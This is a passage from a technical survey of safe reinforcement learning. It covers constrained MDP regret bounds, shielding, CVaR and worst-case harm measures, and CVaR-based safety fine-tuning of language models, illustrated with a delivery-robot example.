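| 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 5.3% | 0.11 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.46 | 7.0 | 8.3% | 0.17 |
| 225 | 25 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 3,600 | 2,500 | 0.08 | 2.1 | 45% | 0.91 |

The robot drives slowly for its first 100 trips. It then drives fast with probability 1/19, about 5.3 per cent. At that probability, even if fast trips caused harm of 10, the expected harm would be 1/19 × 10 + 18/19 × 0.5 = 1, which is the limit. Each fast trip narrows the range of harm that fast trips might cause and allows a higher probability next time. The probability rises towards 50 per cent, the best policy within the limit, without exceeding it.

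Kitamura and colleagues prove that the number of episodes that need the safe policy grows only logarithmically with K. They first analyse a simplified version in which each episode is a single decision. In that version, raising K from a million to a billion less than doubles their bound on the number of these episodes (for δ = 0.01).

Regret is still of order √K, but it is multiplied by 1/ξ. Suppose the learner's uncertainty about the harm of the best policy is u. To pass the pessimistic test, the learner can mix the best policy with the safe one, giving the safe one a weight of about u/(ξ + u), which is at most u/ξ. The reward it gives up is proportional to that weight. Because u shrinks roughly like 1/√k over the episodes, the losses add up to about √K/ξ. Reducing the margin ξ from 1 to 0.1 therefore makes this part of the regret ten times as large. Another term, which grows with K only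 through logarithms, is proportional to 1/ξ² and becomes a hundred times as large. Earlier work proved that the 1/ξ² term is unavoidable, but nobody knows whether the factor of 1/ξ on √K is.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues had already proved similar guarantees in 2021 for problems small enough to keep a separate record of every state and action. Their algorithm solves a large linear program in each episode. Kitamura and colleagues avoid this by assuming that rewards, harms and transitions all depend linearly on a known list of features. They also use the penalty λ from Lagrangian methods. Those methods raise λ a little after a breach, but Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm sets it before the episode begins, repeatedly halving an interval until it finds nearly the smallest penalty whose policy passes the pessimistic test. If even the largest penalty's policy fails, the algorithm runs the safe policy.

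Kitamura and colleagues tested the algorithm on small random decision processes and on a simulated wireless base station that had to limit its use of a fast transmission service. The algorithm had no violations and stopped using the safe policy after about 10,000 episodes. An earlier algorithm without the pessimistic estimate kept breaking the limit. However, the proof doesn't cover the settings in these tests, because they tuned the width of the plausible ranges by hand, using a factor of 1 or 2 where the theorem requires at least about 20. The theorem also applies only when every episode starts in the same state and there is a single harm limit. Li and colleagues handle several limits at once, but only for problems with few states and actions.

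### The price of strictness

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculated how many episodes a learner needs to find a good policy, with and without permission to exceed the limit slightly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers are

SAH³/ε² if small violations are allowed, and

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if none are.

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and H here is the number of steps in an episode. The policy's expected reward may fall short of the best by at most ε, and a "small" violation is also at most ε. The symbol ζ is the gap between the harm limit and the expected harm of the safest possible policy, so no strictly safe policy can have a margin ξ larger than ζ.

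Dividing the second number by the first gives H²/ζ², which is 10,000 for H = 10 and ζ = 0.1. With 10 states, 4 actions and ε = 1, the learner needs on the order of 40,000 episodes if small violations are allowed and 400 million if they aren't.

The ratio is so large because the learner has to estimate harm much more precisely. To be sure of staying within the limit, it has to aim Δ below it, which can reduce its reward by up to ΔH/ζ. To keep that loss below ε, Liu, Li and Yang set Δ to ζε/(2H), which is 0.005 in the example. The learner must therefore estimate harm to within about 0.005 instead of about 1. Ignoring the factor of 2, that is 100 times as precise, and the number of samples grows with the square of the precision.

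Liu, Li and Yang also show that neither number can be substantially improved. The first matches the known minimum for learning with no harm limit, so adding a limit that the learner may break slightly makes learning almost no harder. The second matches a minimum that holds even for a learner that can test any action in any state at any time.

In this result, "no violation" applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. The algorithm may still break the limit while learning that policy, so the factor of 10,000 does not measure how much more data it would need to stay safe throughout learning. That amount seems to depend on the margin in a similar way, though. Dividing Kitamura and colleagues' regret bound by K shows that the average shortfall drops below ε after a number of episodes proportional to 1/(ε²ξ²), again leaving out logarithms.

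The designers can reduce the ratio by raising the limit. If they raise it by 0.9 in the example, ζ becomes 1 and the ratio falls from 10,000 to 100. Strictly enforcing a limit that even the safest policy barely meets makes the ratio very large, but raising the limit permits more harm.

### Three demands that researchers call safe

All of these guarantees concern expected harm. A policy that causes a harm of 60 with probability 1 in 100 in each episode has an expected harm of 0.6 per episode, so it stays within a limit of 1. Over 1,000 episodes it would cause ten disasters on average, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000.

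Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety limit. Three demands account for most of the confusion:

- a limit on expected harm per episode, E[total harm] ≤ d
- a limit on harm at every step
- a limit on the harm that actually occurs in an episode, P[total harm ≤ d] = 1. Mathematicians say that such a limit holds *almost surely*.

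The table applies them to three policies, with a limit of 1 per episode and 0.5 per step.

| Policy | Expected harm per episode | Harm at every step | Actual harm per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm 60 in a single step, in 1 episode out of 100 | passes (0.6) | fails | fails |
| Harm 0.1 in each of 20 steps | fails (2) | passes | fails |
| Harm 0.8 in one step of every episode | passes (0.8) | fails | passes |

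A policy that meets the limit on actual harm also meets the same limit on expected harm, because an average can't exceed a limit that none of the values exceeds. Otherwise, passing one test doesn't imply passing another. A limit at every step can be stricter than necessary. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can safely use a lot of power for a moment as long as it doesn't drain its battery.

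A limit on each step can still be a limit on average harm. Li and colleagues guarantee that their learner never exceeds a limit on the expected harm at each step. If the harm of 60 were equally likely to occur at any of 20 steps, the expected harm at each step would be only 0.03, and the policy would pass.

Many engineers use a fourth kind of limit, on the probability of an accident. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of entering an unsafe state is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that number below 0.01 keeps the probability below 1 per cent. But this test can be too strict. A robot with a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck in an unsafe place for 50 steps has an expected 0.5 unsafe steps, so it fails even though its accident probability is acceptable.

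In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) limit the probability of an accident directly. Of the directions that respect the limit, their method changes the policy in the one closest to the fastest improvement. They prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability any excess over the limit stays below a fixed amount throughout training. Designers can cancel this amount by tightening the limit in advance. The guarantee weakens with each update. If each update has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one of 1,000 updates fails is up to 1 in 100. The method works with large neural networks, and they used it to train a humanoid robot and a small drone. They acknowledge that their implementation doesn't meet all the assumptions of the proof. Both machines also learned only in simulation, so the hardware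 tests don't show how safe it would be to learn in the real world.

### Limiting the harm that actually occurs

One way to limit actual harm is to set the limit on expected harm to zero. When harm can't be negative, its expected value is zero only if it almost surely never happens. *SB-TRPO* (2025) recommends a zero limit for damage to expensive robots or accidents with autonomous cars, and argues that any positive limit is an arbitrary level of "acceptable risk".

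However, the algorithms described above do not work with a limit of zero. Expected harm cannot be below zero, so the margin ξ would be zero and the regret bounds, which contain 1/ξ, would be infinite. Kitamura and colleagues point out that a limit at every step is equivalent to a limit of zero on the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Their own algorithm could not enforce the limit in that form, because no policy would count as strictly safe.

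*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead allows some harm per episode and lets the policy observe how much more is allowed. Suppose the robot starts each trip with a budget of 1, and each scrape against a wall uses up 0.4. Two scrapes leave 0.2, and a third would take the budget below zero. The robot can therefore learn to take more care as the budget runs down. The method works with any standard learning algorithm.

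If the budget falls below zero, the robot receives a large penalty in place of its reward. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) notes that this becomes an almost-sure limit only as the penalty goes to infinity. With a penalty of 100, a 1 in 10,000 chance of overspending lowers the robot's expected reward by only 0.01, so it may well take that risk. The robot also has to learn which actions use up the budget, and the method alone doesn't stop it from overspending while it learns.

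*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) gives the learner a damage signal separate from the reward. The algorithm uses this signal to identify state-action pairs from which the current policy could break the rules. It can be added to existing learning methods and needs no model of the environment, but without a model the learner has to discover the first dangerous actions by taking them.

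### Shields and what they must know

A *shield* is a separate program that prevents those first mistakes by checking each action before the system carries it out and replacing any that could lead to a violation. The planner in the 2016 driving paper works similarly, rejecting paths that come too close to other vehicles. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), designers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never enters the crossing while the light is red". Software then builds a shield from these rules and a simplified model of the environment. Because the shield doesn't depend on the learner's internal workings, it can supervise a neural network that nobody fully understands.

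The main weakness is the need for a model. As the 2017 paper acknowledges, designers need at least an approximate account of which actions are unsafe and when. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics a strong assumption, and adds that most shielding methods make it. *RECREG* (2026) has one mode that guarantees safety from the start of training, but only with full knowledge of the transition probabilities. Another mode needs no model and learns to estimate the danger of each action. It guarantees that this estimate converges, but not that the early episodes are safe.

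In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace exact knowledge with data collected beforehand from earlier runs or a simulator. They use these data to calculate a range for each unknown transition probability that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield uses the worst values in those ranges and keeps a budget for the probability of a violation.

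Suppose the remaining budget is 1 per cent, and an action might lead to a slippery ramp, where even the most careful policy has a 5 per cent chance of an accident. Everywhere else the robot can avoid accidents completely. If the data show that the action leads to the ramp at most 10 per cent of the time, it uses up at most 0.5 per cent (0.1 × 5 per cent), and the shield allows it. If the data can't rule out 30 per cent, the action might use up 1.5 per cent, and the shield blocks it. More data narrow the ranges, so the shield blocks fewer harmless actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield never blocks a policy that would be safe under all the probabilities in the ranges. They also found that shields built from single best estimates can fail to keep the system safe.

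This guarantee limits the probability of a violation but does not rule one out. It also requires that someone has already collected the data, including data about dangerous situations. Collecting the data in a simulator is harmless, but the ranges then describe the simulator, and the guarantee carries over only if the real world behaves the same way.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) presents a method that learns a model of the system's dynamics during use and estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are. When an action might be unsafe, a backup controller takes over. Designers have to supply that controller and a set of states that the system never leaves while the controller is running. They also have to assume that small changes in state or action have small effects. The backup controller has the same role as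 the strictly safe policy in Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm. Both were safe when the designers checked them, but if a robot's brakes wear out later, the system may switch to a backup controller that can no longer stop the robot in time.

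## CVaR, the average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average harm in the worst fraction τ of cases, where the designer chooses τ. A limit on CVaR is a compromise between a limit on expected harm, which can allow rare disasters, and a limit on actual harm, which rules out a policy even if it breaches the limit only once in a billion episodes.

### From value at risk to CVaR

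An older measure, *value at risk*, comes from banking. The value at risk at level τ is the smallest number that harm exceeds in at most a fraction τ of cases. Suppose the delivery robot makes ten trips, with harms of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 18. At τ = 0.2 the value at risk is 3, because only two of the ten harms exceed it. CVaR is the average of those two harms, (5 + 18)/2 = 11.5.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a way to compute both numbers at once. It rests on the formula

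CVaR_τ(X) = the minimum, over all numbers b, of b + E[max(0, X − b)]/τ,

where X is the harm and b is a guess at the value at risk. For the ten trips and τ = 0.2, it gives the following values.

| b | Average excess over b | b + excess/0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 15 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 14 |
| 18 | 0 | 18 |

Raising b by 1 adds 1 to the first term. It also reduces the excess by 1 in every case above b, which lowers the second term by the share of such cases divided by τ. Raising b therefore lowers the total as long as more than a fraction τ of cases lie above it, and stops doing so at the value at risk. The formula also works when the tail includes only part of a case. At τ = 0.25 the tail holds two and a half trips, and b = 3 gives 3 + 1.7/0.25 = 9.8.

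At τ = 1 the tail contains every trip, and b = 0 gives the mean, 3. At τ = 0.1 or less the tail contains only the worst trip, and CVaR is 18. For rewards, where low values are bad, the formula becomes the maximum over b of b − E[max(0, b − X)]/τ.

Value at risk doesn't depend on how bad the tail is. If the harm from the robot's worst trip had been 1,800 instead of 18, the value at risk at τ = 0.2 would still be 3, while CVaR would rise to 902.5.

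Value at risk can also penalise diversification. Suppose a company sends two parcels worth 100 each, and each van independently has a 4 per cent chance of a crash that destroys its load. With both parcels in one van, the company loses 200 with probability 4 per cent, so the value at risk at 5 per cent is 0. With two vans, the chance of losing at least one parcel is 7.84 per cent, so the value at risk rises to 100. CVaR falls from 160 to about 103, as it should, because the company is now much less likely to lose both parcels. The CVaR of combined risks is never greater than the sum of their separate CVaRs.

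The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with *expected shortfall* partly for the first of these reasons, to capture tail risk. The Bank for International Settlements defines expected shortfall as the average of losses beyond the value at risk. The Committee's *Internal models approach* now requires banks to compute it daily at the 97.5th percentile (τ = 0.025).

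CVaR is hard to estimate because it depends on rare episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes gives only ten from which to estimate CVaR at 1 per cent, and those ten may not include the worst that can happen. If one episode in 10,000 causes 10,000 units of harm and the others cause none, the true CVaR at 1 per cent is 100 units. About 90 per cent of such tests would contain no harmful episode, giving an estimate of zero. The Basel Committee addresses the same problem by requiring banks to calibrate the measure to a period of stress, chosen from data that go back at least to 2007. For risks with too little data, a bank that can't offer an acceptable stress scenario must assume the maximum possible loss.

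### Why the learner needs a running budget

In an episode with several decisions, the best action under CVaR can depend on harm the system has already done. Suppose the robot's trip has two legs. The first leg causes harm of 0 or 6 with equal probability, whatever the robot chooses. On the second leg, the pavement always causes harm of 3, while the cycle path causes harm of 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise none. With τ = 0.5, the four possible plans score as follows.

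| Route after harm 0 | Route after harm 6 | Average total harm | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pavement | pavement | 6 | 9 |
| cycle path | cycle path | 5 | 8.8 |
| pavement | cycle path | 5.5 | 8 |
| cycle path | pavement | 5.5 | 9.2 |

A robot that minimises average harm always takes the cycle path, whatever happened on the first leg. The plan with the lowest CVaR requires the robot to remember the first leg, but standard algorithms choose an action from the current state alone, and the robot is at the same junction however the first leg went.

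The robot has to remember how much harm has already occurred, because it can treat b in the formula as a harm budget for the whole trip. For the best plan, b can be 6. After a first leg with no harm, the pavement's harm of 3 fits within the budget, while the cycle path might exceed it by 4. After a harm of 6, the budget is used up and every further unit counts in full, so the robot picks the route with the lower average harm.

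*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) applies this idea to rewards. The learner adds the remaining budget to the state and subtracts each reward from the budget as it arrives. A policy that sees the state and the budget can do as well as one that sees the entire history. Sauté RL also shows the policy a remaining budget, but there the designers fix the initial amount, while here the learner also has to find the best starting value.

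In *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove that the reward so far is enough extra information for any score that weights outcomes by their rank, including CVaR. Since the budget can take any value, they round it to a grid, which lowers the score by no more than the grid spacing. The computation can still be heavy, because with the spacing that Wang and colleagues choose, running time grows with the square of the number of episodes.

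Under the best plan in the example, the robot takes the gamble only after it has already done harm. Once an episode is certain to fall in the tail, CVaR depends on the average harm and not on its spread. The people on the cycle path may reasonably object that a bad first leg is no reason to expose them to a 20 per cent chance of harm 10.

### Applying CVaR at each step

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter version, called *iterated* CVaR. It applies the measure afresh at every step. Written for harm, the score of an action is

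harm now + CVaR_τ of the score of the next state.

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the episode. Each state's score summarises everything that may follow, so the learner does not need a budget.

The two versions can give different answers. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the robot can take either a detour that always does harm 20 or a ramp. The ramp is wet with probability 10 per cent, and on a wet ramp the robot has a 10 per cent chance of sliding into someone, which does harm 100.

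- Over the whole trip, the ramp has a 1 per cent chance of harm 100, so its CVaR is 0.01 × 100/0.1 = 10. The robot takes the ramp.
- Step by step, the worst tenth of outcomes on a wet ramp consists entirely of slides, so a wet ramp scores 100. The worst tenth of arrivals consists entirely of wet ramps, so the ramp as a whole also scores 100. The robot takes the detour.

After two steps, the stepwise score averages over the worst tenth of the worst tenth. Over ten steps it can depend on only one path in 10 billion, and as τ goes to zero it becomes the worst total on any possible path.

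Du and colleagues recommend whole-episode CVaR for fields such as finance, where a bad situation costs money but does not kill anyone. They recommend the stepwise version where the system must avoid catastrophic states throughout. Their example is an unmanned helicopter that has a small chance of a sensor or control failure at every moment and must not crash even if one occurs.

This is a good reason for caution at each step, but the score is hard to interpret. If the robot discovered the water and the slide in a single step, that step would have a 1 per cent chance of harm 100. The stepwise score would then be 10, and the robot would take the ramp. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) notes that such measures are not "law-invariant", meaning that two policies with the same probability of each total harm can get different scores. A regulator who limited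 stepwise CVaR would also have to specify the length of a step.

### What learning about the tail costs

*CVaR regret* compares tails instead of averages. For each episode, it subtracts the CVaR of the reward under the learner's policy from the CVaR under the best policy, then adds up these differences across episodes. The best policy is the one with the highest CVaR, so it depends on τ.

For bandits with A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues proved that for every algorithm there is some problem on which its CVaR regret over K episodes is at least of order √(AK/τ). This bound is ten times as large at τ = 0.01 as at τ = 1. The proof uses two actions that are nearly indistinguishable.

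1. One action pays 0 with probability τ and otherwise 1. Its worst fraction τ consists entirely of zeros, so its CVaR is 0.
2. The other pays 0 slightly less often, with probability τ − ε. Its CVaR is ε/τ.
3. Telling them apart takes about τ/ε² trials. If the gap in CVaR is g = ε/τ, this equals 1/(τg²).

With g = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 trials to detect the gap in CVaR, compared with about 100 to detect the same gap between two averages. Only one trial in a hundred falls in the tail, so the learner needs a hundred times as many trials to collect as much relevant data. Regret grows with the square root of this factor, so it is ten times larger.

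Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. It works like UCB, but the uncertainty bonus applies to the average shortfall below b. That shortfall is zero except in about a fraction τ of cases, so its variance is at most τ and the bonus can be multiplied by √τ. The CVaR formula then divides by τ, which leaves a factor of 1/√τ. An ordinary bonus would leave 1/τ, which is 100 instead of 10 when τ = 0.01.

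The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With four actions, τ = 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, the proven limit drops below the largest possible regret only after about 8 million episodes.

For Markov decision processes with S states and a total episode reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the lower bound becomes √(SAK/τ). Bastani and colleagues proved the first CVaR regret bound for these problems in 2022. The method of Wang and colleagues improves that bound by a factor of S√H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. This factor is about 316 for 100 states and 10 steps. Their general bound is √(SAK)/τ, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(1/τ), again ten at τ = 0.01.

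The better bound that closes this gap has been proved only when the total reward under every policy varies continuously, with no range of values that is extremely unlikely. This condition lets the learner locate the edge of the tail. Without it, more data may not help. If a fair coin pays 0 or 1, for example, the median of an odd number of flips is equally likely to be 0 or 1, however many flips the learner observes. Many tasks that only succeed or fail don't meet the condition, and nobody knows whether the better bound holds for them.

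Stepwise CVaR can be far harder to learn. The regret bound of Du and colleagues contains the smaller of two factors. The first is 1/√(τ^(H−1)), which is about 32,000 for τ = 0.1 and ten steps. The second depends on the smallest chance with which any policy visits a state that it can reach, and is 100 if that chance is 1 in 10,000. Du and colleagues show that the second kind of factor also appears in the lower bound. A highly cautious learner has to find out about dangerous states that it rarely visits.

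Wang and colleagues claim too much when they say that low CVaR regret guarantees safe exploration. Their algorithm, like UCB, is optimistic about uncertain actions, so a robot following it would still try the stairs.

### Tails of reward, harm and regret

These regret bounds all concern the tail of reward. In the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues object that a risk measure on reward mixes up the task with safety. A trip may have a low reward because the robot arrived late or hit somebody. Training on the worst trips might improve the score by making the robot more punctual but no safer.

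The natural reply is to keep harm separate and limit its tail:

maximise R(π) subject to CVaR_τ(harm) ≤ d.

Ray and colleagues list a CVaR limit among the constraints available to designers. The policy from earlier, which does harm 60 in one episode out of 100, meets a limit of 1 on expected harm but fails the same limit on CVaR, since its CVaR is 6 at τ = 0.1 and 60 at τ = 0.01. Any policy that meets a CVaR limit of d also has an expected harm of at most d, and its harm exceeds d in no more than a fraction τ of episodes.

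Designers whose software can only limit averages can still keep CVaR below a limit d if harm is never negative. CVaR is then at most the average harm divided by τ, so keeping average harm below τd is enough. At τ = 0.01, average harm must stay below one hundredth of d, which will rule out many policies that meet the CVaR limit.

The tail of harm per episode describes what might happen to one passenger or patient. A company that deploys one learner may also want to know how badly the entire run could go. It can measure this with the CVaR of total regret across runs, with regret defined as usual. The worst cases are then entire runs, such as those in which the robot wrongly abandoned the road.

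*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) also draws the world at random, from a list of possible decision processes with a probability for each (a *prior*). The learner then runs K episodes in that world. The score is the CVaR of regret over both sources of chance, under the prior that makes it hardest to keep low.

A small τ adds little to this score. Its lower bound grows with √ln(1/(4τ)), whereas CVaR regret for rewards grows with √(1/τ).

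| τ | Factor for the tail of reward, √(1/τ) | Factor for the tail of regret, √ln(1/(4τ)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 2.8 |

The difference comes from what the learner has to find out. Regret here concerns average rewards, and the learner can become much more certain about an average with only a little more data. To learn how bad a rare outcome is, it needs enough trials to see that outcome.

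Bongole and colleagues get their upper bound from an existing algorithm whose regret is of order √K, except with probability at most δ. They set δ to τ/(KH). Regret can't exceed KH, so the failures add at most KH × δ/τ = 1 to the CVaR. The heavy tail of regret described earlier belongs to algorithms tuned for the lowest possible expected regret, so it doesn't contradict this result. For a fixed number of states, the two bounds grow at the same rate with steps, actions and episodes, and differ by a factor of √ln(1/τ). But the constants make the guarantee useless for most real systems. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and τ = 0.01, one term of the upper bound alone is nearly 200 billion after a million episodes, when the largest possible regret is 10 million.

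### Training language models on their worst answers

Developers usually use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* to train a language model to give answers people like. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. A newer method, *Safe RLHF*, trains a separate network to rate harmfulness and limits the average rating, so very safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

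*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to this training. The method generates several answers, ranks them by reward and updates the model on the lowest-ranked ones. The resulting model avoided toxic text better than one trained with the standard method, but its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was slightly higher.

That method needs a separate model for every value of τ. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes τ as an input. A small network turns τ into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's weights, and another learns the threshold b in the CVaR formula. They trained at τ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at values in between. Their model had about 1 per cent more parameters and took 8 per cent longer to train than a model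 with a fixed τ.

The table gives CVaR scores for the smallest model (70 million parameters) on two tasks: giving harmless answers and continuing film reviews positively. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Harmlessness, τ = 0.2 | Harmlessness, τ = 0.8 | Positive reviews, τ = 0.2 | Positive reviews, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at τ = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at τ = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
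| Separate model for each tested τ | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the separate ones. Telling the untrained model in the prompt how cautious to be gave a harmlessness score of only 0.98 at τ = 0.2. On film reviews, the model trained at 0.1 does worse than the one trained at 0.9 when the test covers most of the distribution. This is weak evidence that caution worsens results on broader tests, because results on that task varied by about 0.25 between runs. On harmlessness, where the variation was small relative to the main difference, the cautious model did better at both levels.

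The CVaR in these experiments is poorly suited to detecting rare catastrophes. It averages the worst fifth of a model's answers, so a catastrophic answer that occurs once in a million would hardly affect it. Liu and colleagues also compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, so a rare prompt that reliably produces dangerous answers can have little effect on the final score.

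*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) avoids that second problem by pooling prompts and answers into one distribution of harm. The method compares this distribution with that of the model before safety training, matching the worst answer against the worst and so on down the ranks, and requires a minimum total improvement. Designers choose how much weight each rank gets, and putting all the weight on the worst fraction produces a CVaR version.

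They tested a model with 3 billion parameters, training each version three times. The harmfulness network classified 55 per cent of answers as safe before safety training, 93 per cent after Safe RLHF and 97 per cent after the CVaR version. The reward network gave the CVaR version's answers lower scores for helpfulness than Safe RLHF's. The CVaR version also did less harm in the tail than Safe RLHF but more on average, and both differences were more than four times the standard deviation between runs. A team that ranked the two models by average harm would have picked Safe RLHF.

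The same network had guided the training, so an independent test matters more. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, another company's model rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6 per cent of comparisons, more harmful in 24.9 per cent, and tied in the rest. With standard deviations of 7 or 8 points, the difference is not a clear advantage. The theoretical guarantee is also conditional, because the training constraint counts improvements at some ranks without subtracting deterioration at others. CVaR is certain to improve by the required amount only if no rank in the tail gets worse.

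Training wastes more samples as τ gets smaller. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that simple CVaR training discards every sample outside the tail, or 99 per cent of samples at τ = 0.01. The paper's method generates low-reward answers more often, so that the model gets more corrections for rare failures.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar idea to measurement. It alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and weights each by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. If the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten, each such answer from the unsafe version counts for 1/10,000. A few hundred samples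 can then replace millions. The estimate can still miss harmful answers that the unsafe version seldom gives.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) observes that CVaR training can lower a model's highest risk scores without making them easier to forecast, and instead trains the model so that forecasts of its tail are accurate. Developers about to release a system to millions of people may find a known risk more useful than a slightly lower one that they can't estimate.

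Developers can also control tail risk after training. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses human ratings to hold the tail risk of a model's answers at a chosen level. A refusal counts as zero harm, so a model can meet any limit by refusing everything. Like the cost rate, this score is hard to interpret without a measure of usefulness.

### Choosing τ, and the conflict with expected utility

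The choice of τ can decide which system scores better, as it did for learners A and B. Banks have a standard value because a regulator imposed one. Liu and colleagues think that no single value is likely to suit all applications and users, so they let the user choose. That is reasonable for film reviews, but harder to defend when the harm falls on someone other than the user who asked for less caution.

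At a fixed τ, a single disaster also adds less to CVaR as a system runs more episodes. Learner B's one disaster in 1,000 episodes gave it a CVaR of 6 at τ = 1 per cent. In a million episodes, the same disaster would give it a CVaR of only 0.006, though the harm to the person would be the same.

A deeper objection is that CVaR can break the consistency rules behind expected utility. On the second leg of the robot's trip, with τ = 0.5, the pavement has a CVaR of 3 and the cycle path has one of 4, so the robot prefers the pavement. But if a coin flip first decides whether the robot goes out, and staying in does no harm, the scores before the flip are different. The pavement still scores 3, but the cycle path scores 2 because its chance of a harm of 10 has halved. The robot therefore plans to take the cycle path, but prefers the pavement once it learns that it is going out. Someone who maximises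 expected utility would never switch, since staying in is the same under both plans.

The conflict arises because CVaR weights outcomes by rank, giving the worst fraction τ a weight of 1/τ and the rest zero. Within that fraction, every unit of harm counts equally, so one disaster can still score the same as many small injuries. Designers can again correct this by assigning deaths a much larger number, but a defender of expected utility will then ask why they still need CVaR.

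One reason to use CVaR is that designers may not trust their probabilities. CVaR equals the highest expected harm that can result from changing the probabilities, if none can be multiplied by more than 1/τ. Wang and colleagues mention this link to planning under an uncertain model as a reason to use CVaR. For the cycle path and τ = 0.5, the worst change doubles the chance of harm 10 from 0.2 to 0.4, and expected harm becomes 4. Designers who think their accident probabilities could be too low by a factor of 100 therefore have a reason to choose τ = 0.01. This doesn't help with an accident that has probability zero in their model, because multiplying zero by 100 still gives zero.

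## The worst single failure

As the fraction τ shrinks, CVaR averages over fewer and fewer episodes, until only the worst one remains. If X_i is the harm in episode i, then over K episodes

Maximum harm = the largest of X_1, X_2, …, X_K.

Unlike CVaR, this score doesn't fall as harmless episodes follow a disaster. Learner B's harm of 60 still scores 60 after a million of them. The score's weakness, as with learners A and B, is that it doesn't depend on how often a harm occurs.

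### Three meanings of "worst"

The *observed worst* is the largest harm in the episodes so far. The *expected worst* is the average of the largest harm over a deployment of a given size. The *worst possible* harm is the largest that could occur, however unlikely.

Suppose the delivery robot causes harm of 2 on one trip in 10, 60 on one in 1,000, 10,000 on one in a million, and none on the rest.

| Trips | Most likely worst harm | Expected worst harm | Worst possible harm |
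|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 49 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 1,006 | 10,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The robot is the same in every row. The worst harm observed never falls as the robot makes more trips, and the worst harm expected rises with the number of trips planned. The number of episodes, here trips, is called *exposure*, and only the worst possible harm doesn't depend on it.

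Comparing two systems by their observed or expected worst failure is therefore fair only at equal exposure. Suppose two companies run identical robots, and no two trips do the same harm. If one company makes ten times as many trips as the other, it has a 10/11 (91 per cent) chance of having the worst trip, so its robots will probably look more dangerous although they are not. A tester can correct for this by dividing the longer record into blocks as long as the shorter one, finding the worst harm in each block, and averaging the results.

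The expected worst harm grows with the number of episodes, at a rate that depends on the tail of the harm distribution. If the harm per episode is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, the expected worst is about 7.5 over 1,000 episodes and 14.4 over a million. If the chance of harm above x is instead 1/x, one episode in n exceeds a harm of n, so going from 1,000 episodes to a million multiplies that level by 1,000. After the first thousand episodes, a tester may have seen too few severe cases to tell which kind of tail the system has.

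### What a clean test rules out

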